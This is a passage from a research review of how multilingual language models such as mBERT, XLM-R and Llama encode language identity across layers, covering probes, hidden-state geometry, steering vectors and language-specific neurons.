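Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method that changes all the layers to make the correct answers less likely. With English questions alone, it lowered chemistry accuracy from 86% to 28% in English and to between 43% and 55% in the other languages. With Hindi questions alone, accuracy fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi but didn't change in the other six languages. A model can therefore lose access to an answer in one language and keep it in the rest. This could happen in a model with shared middle layers if the method blocked only the route into or out of those layers for Hindi. It would also happen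 if the extra training had stored the Hindi answers separately.

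## 2019 to 2026: whether language identity disappears in the shared layers

Researchers often call the middle layers of multilingual models language-agnostic. Taken literally, this would mean that the hidden state for "chien" no longer shows that the word was French. But the term covers three separate questions:

- Can a probe read the language from a hidden state?
- Does language dominate the geometry, so that a sentence lies closer to unrelated sentences in its own language than to its translation?
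- Does later processing depend on the language information, so that changing it changes the output?

A probe can identify the language perfectly from a layer even when a tagger using that layer treats French like English. This can happen if one direction in the hidden state marks French and the tagger ignores that direction. "First align, then predict" therefore doesn't require language identity to disappear from the shared layers.

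### Reading the language from each layer

Wu and Dredze expected mBERT's higher layers to abstract away from individual languages. They took Wikipedia text in 99 languages, pooled the hidden states of two sentences at a time without regard to word order, and trained a linear classifier to identify the language. It was right about 96% of the time at every layer they tested. They suggest that pre-training may encourage this, because filling a gap in a French sentence requires information about the missing word's language.

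A text's vocabulary largely reveals its language before the first Transformer layer, and that information can persist through the later layers. A harder test is whether the hidden states also reflect the language's grammatical features.

Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, probed for 25 such properties, including whether a language has definite articles and whether its verbs precede their objects. They trained the probes on one language from each of seven related pairs, such as Russian and Ukrainian, and tested them on the other. They compared four encoders. mBERT and XLM-R learned only from monolingual text. LASER, a five-layer recurrent network, learned to translate, and XLM, a Transformer, learned to fill gaps in both monolingual text and pairs of translated sentences.

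In mBERT and XLM-R, the probes' scores were stable through all the layers. In LASER and XLM, they were highest in Layers 1 and 2 and then declined steadily. One of the properties probed was whether a language has verbs that switch to an unrelated form for some tenses, as "go" does with "went". In the last layer, the F1 for this property was 0.94 for mBERT and 0.98 for XLM-R, but 0.65 for XLM and 0.46 for LASER, compared with 0.40 for randomised encoders. The F1 for the order of object and verb, also in the last layer, was at least 0.94 in all four models.

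Choenni and Shutova attribute the difference to the training objectives. A translation encoder has to convey a sentence's meaning, and the decoder needs the grammar of the target language, not the source. XLM can predict a masked word in one language from the translation next to it. Training puts no comparable pressure on mBERT and XLM-R to lose information about the input language.

Four models are few for such a conclusion, and these differ in other ways too, since LASER isn't a Transformer and XLM was trained on only 15 languages. The paired design also means that a probe could detect Ukrainian's similarity to Russian and give the Russian answer. This can't explain all the results, because the probes sometimes succeeded where a test language differed from its closest relative in the training data.

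### Parallel sentences in Llama 3.2

Most claims about language-agnostic middle layers now concern generative models. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenged them with the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and did the following at every layer:

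1. Average the token vectors of each sentence.
2. Average all the sentence vectors of each language to find that language's centre.
3. Measure the cosine distance from each sentence to the three centres.

If a layer represented only content, a sentence would be about equally far from all three centres, and roughly a third of sentences would lie nearest their own language's centre by chance. The table shows the actual percentages at four layers, along with those from a second test on TED talk transcripts.

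| Layer | Parliament: Portuguese | Spanish | French | TED: Portuguese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| 16 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

Layer 8 separates the languages slightly less well than Layers 1 and 16, but the lowest values for both kinds of text are in Layers 2 and 3. The lowest of all, for French talks at Layer 3, is still 92.1%. The result is more striking because Portuguese and Spanish are closely related.

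Martins and Dunn also trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell about 200 languages apart. Its F1, averaged over the languages, was 0.91 at Layer 1 and between 0.88 and 0.90 at every other layer. Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, so the classifier recognised many that the model has probably learned poorly. The classifier may have relied mostly on surface features such as script. Thai, the only language in the data written in the Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer. Hindi scored at most 0.77 because the classifier confused it with other languages that use the same script.

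### Sentences that belong to two languages

Some sentences are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn collected about 70 of them and measured their distances to the centres from the parliamentary text. They conclude that the model leans towards Spanish, but the results vary a lot between layers:

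| Layers | Nearest centre for most of the ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Portuguese |
| 4–7 | Spanish |
| 8 | Portuguese |
| 9–14 | Spanish |
| 15–16 | French |

None of these sentences could be French, yet at Layer 15 even the versions preceded by a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence were all nearest the French centre. The short news sentences may differ from parliamentary speeches in ways unrelated to language, so centres from one kind of text may not reliably identify the language of the other. This makes the lean towards Spanish doubtful.

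In another experiment, Martins and Dunn put an unambiguous sentence before each ambiguous one and averaged the vectors of only the ambiguous sentence's tokens. Those tokens were the same in every version, but their vectors moved relative to the language centres, most after a French sentence. The movement was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last. So the language information in a hidden state probably comes from the surrounding text as well as from the token itself.

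Portuguese context moved the vectors more than Spanish context did, which Martins and Dunn take as further evidence that the sentences started closer to Spanish. But in their examples, the Spanish context means "There's no way out" and the Portuguese one means "I informed him about this yesterday", so some of the difference could come from meaning rather than language.

### Separate clusters with the same content

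Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor organising the sentence vectors, even when content is the same, but the distances to the centres don't establish this. In the following invented example, the first number of each hidden state represents content and the second represents language.

| Sentence | English | French | English minus its centre | French minus its centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
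| A | (−4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

The English centre is (0, 1) and the French centre is (0, −1). English sentence C is 4 away from its own centre and √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, from the French one. Each of the six sentences is closest to its own language's centre, and cosine distance gives the same result. A probe could also identify the language without error from the second number.

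Yet language accounts for less than 9% of the variation in these vectors. Every sentence is 2 away from its translation and at least 4 away from any other sentence in its own language. If we subtract each language's centre, the translations coincide exactly. CKA would be 1 even without the subtraction, because it ignores constant shifts.

Testing whether language dominates the geometry requires comparing a sentence's distance to its translation with its distances to other sentences in its own language. Gaschi's team did this for single words with its strong alignment test. Martins and Dunn describe their percentages as such a comparison in places, but their method and table headings refer to distances from the centres.

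Martins and Dunn's results refute the idea that Llama 3.2 1B discards the input language in its middle layers. They accept that the same layers may still represent content in a shared way, alongside a component for the language. This would also fit the experiments in which exchanging hidden states between prompts changed the output language and the concept separately. However, the tests on parallel sentences cover only one small model and three Romance languages.

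The results also do not conflict with the English words that the logit lens finds in middle layers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) distinguishes between inferring a language from a hidden state's position among other states and decoding it through the output vocabulary. A state could lie among the French ones even if decoding it gives the English word "flower" the highest probability. The first method may pick up script, tokenisation or subject matter instead of language. The second works only if the output layer gives meaningful results when applied to intermediate states, which may not be true in early layers.

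### Directions for language and for content

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, looked for the two components directly in the 12-layer XLM-R, using text in 88 languages. For each language and layer, they computed the average hidden state and the directions in which the hidden states vary most around it. A median of 335 directions, out of 768 dimensions, was enough to cover most of the variation. They then removed everything outside those directions:

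projection of x = V Vᵀ (x − μ) + μ

Here μ is the language's average and the columns of V are its main directions. They had the model continue from the projected hidden states and measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

Perplexity would rise only slightly for French text with the French directions and average, for example, but it rose substantially when both came from another language. When Chang and colleagues combined the other language's directions with the text's own average, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the text's own directions. So in those layers, languages vary in similar directions around different centres, much as in the invented example.

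A second measure, which ignores the averages, gave the same result. In Layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was about as large as the effect of rotating one language's space by less than five degrees, or of stretching and squeezing it by a factor of less than 1.6. The sample may make languages look more alike than they are, because 52 of the 88 are Indo-European and only two are African.

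Chang and colleagues also searched for directions that separate particular groups of hidden states. The directions that separate languages stayed nearly the same from Layer 5 to Layer 9. Nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate groups along other directions, regardless of language. A part-of-speech tagger needs directions like these, and they explain how French can remain recognisable in mBERT while a tagger trained on English still works on it. Token positions gave a similar result, which is less surprising because XLM-R adds the same position vectors to the input in every language. The evidence for parts of speech comes from plots and a dictionary-like list of each token's possible tags, so it doesn't show how completely the languages share these directions.

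The separation isn't perfect, since Libovický and colleagues found that a constant shift accounts for only part of the difference between languages in mBERT.

### Changing the language component

To see whether XLM-R uses the language component, Chang and colleagues changed it. They shifted hidden states from one language's average to a target language's and projected them onto the target language's directions. The share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, while the share from the original language's fell from 75% to 21%. Predictions evidently depend on this component, though the test measured only which vocabulary the tokens came from, not whether they made sense.

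*CLaS-Bench* (2026) includes a test of sense as well. It contains 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages and measures how well different methods make a model answer in a chosen language. The most successful method for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also one of the simplest:

h′ = h + α · (μ_target − μ_source) / ‖μ_target − μ_source‖

It adds the difference between two languages' average hidden states, rescaled to length α. Each method's score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and their relevance to the question, which another language model judges. The score is low if either part is low.

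This method averaged 84.5, while adding a written instruction such as "Respond in German" averaged about 67. The method scored 95.4 for German and 96.4 for French. A score of 95 requires a relevance of at least 90%, so most of the content stayed the same when the model switched to these languages. This is good evidence that the model can vary language and content separately. The method failed for some languages that the model probably knows less well, scoring 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese. The comparison with written instructions is somewhat uneven, because the scores use the best layer and strength for each method.

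Linear probes on this model identified the language with over 99% accuracy from Layer 14 upwards, and the languages' average vectors differed most in direction in Layers 22 to 32. A probe can score below 99% and still identify the language well, so *CLaS-Bench* goes too far in concluding that the early layers encode language-agnostic features. In the smaller Llama, the classifier for about 200 languages did best at Layer 1.

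The steering results also suggest that early layers retain language identity, since adding a language vector there can redirect the output. In early layers, a vector of length 1 was enough for a score above 80, while around Layer 20 the best length was 5. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth, which may be why later layers need a larger change.

### Neurons for particular languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked at single neurons, the units in the wide middle part of each layer's feed-forward network. A neuron counts as active when its value is above zero. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each of seven languages, rescaled these shares to add up to one, and computed the entropy:

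entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens but only 3% of English and 3% of Chinese ones. Rescaled to sum to 1, these rates become 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and their entropy is 0.37. A neuron equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out any that were seldom active no matter the language.

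In the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, this gave about 23,000 language-specific neurons. Layer 2 had around 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each. English had 836, while every other language had between about 5,000 and 6,200. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English across several models, probably because English dominates pre-training and relies on more widely used neurons.

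Tang and colleagues then switched off one language's neurons at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the ratings:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese answers | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
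| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |

Performance in each language fell most when its own neurons were switched off, so the model depends on them. But these neurons aren't exclusive to one language, because switching off the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as switching off the French ones.

The small number of such neurons in the middle layers need not contradict Martins and Dunn, because the two studies measure different things. A neuron adds information to the hidden state, whereas a probe has access to everything that has accumulated there. If Layer 2 adds a language component and the following layers leave it unchanged, a probe will find it in all of them, even if few of their neurons are specific to a language. This explanation fits the stable directions that Chang and colleagues found in XLM-R's middle layers. A language component can also be spread over many neurons that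 are each active in several languages.

### Language or script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used the same entropy measure to test what "language-specific" neurons respond to. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into the Latin alphabet and repeated the selection on the converted text. If the neurons encoded the language itself, the two selections should be nearly the same.

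In Llama 3.2 1B, the model that Martins and Dunn studied, the overlap was typically below 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Averaged over languages, it peaked at about 0.3 around Layer 9. The converted text's overlap with the English neurons was close to zero, so it didn't count as English either. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the set of selected neurons much less, particularly for languages with distinctive scripts, where the overlap often exceeded 0.7.

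Much of what these studies call language identity may therefore be script or token identity. That can't explain all of it, because Portuguese and Spanish share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary but still form separate clusters. The conversion was also automatic, and people who type Hindi in Latin letters usually spell it differently, so the models' training data may have contained little text like the converted version.

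Verma and colleagues also found that grammatical properties of languages became easier to read in deeper layers. But when they intervened on different groups of units, text generation was most sensitive to the units that stayed the same when script and word order changed, rather than those that best matched the languages' grammatical properties.
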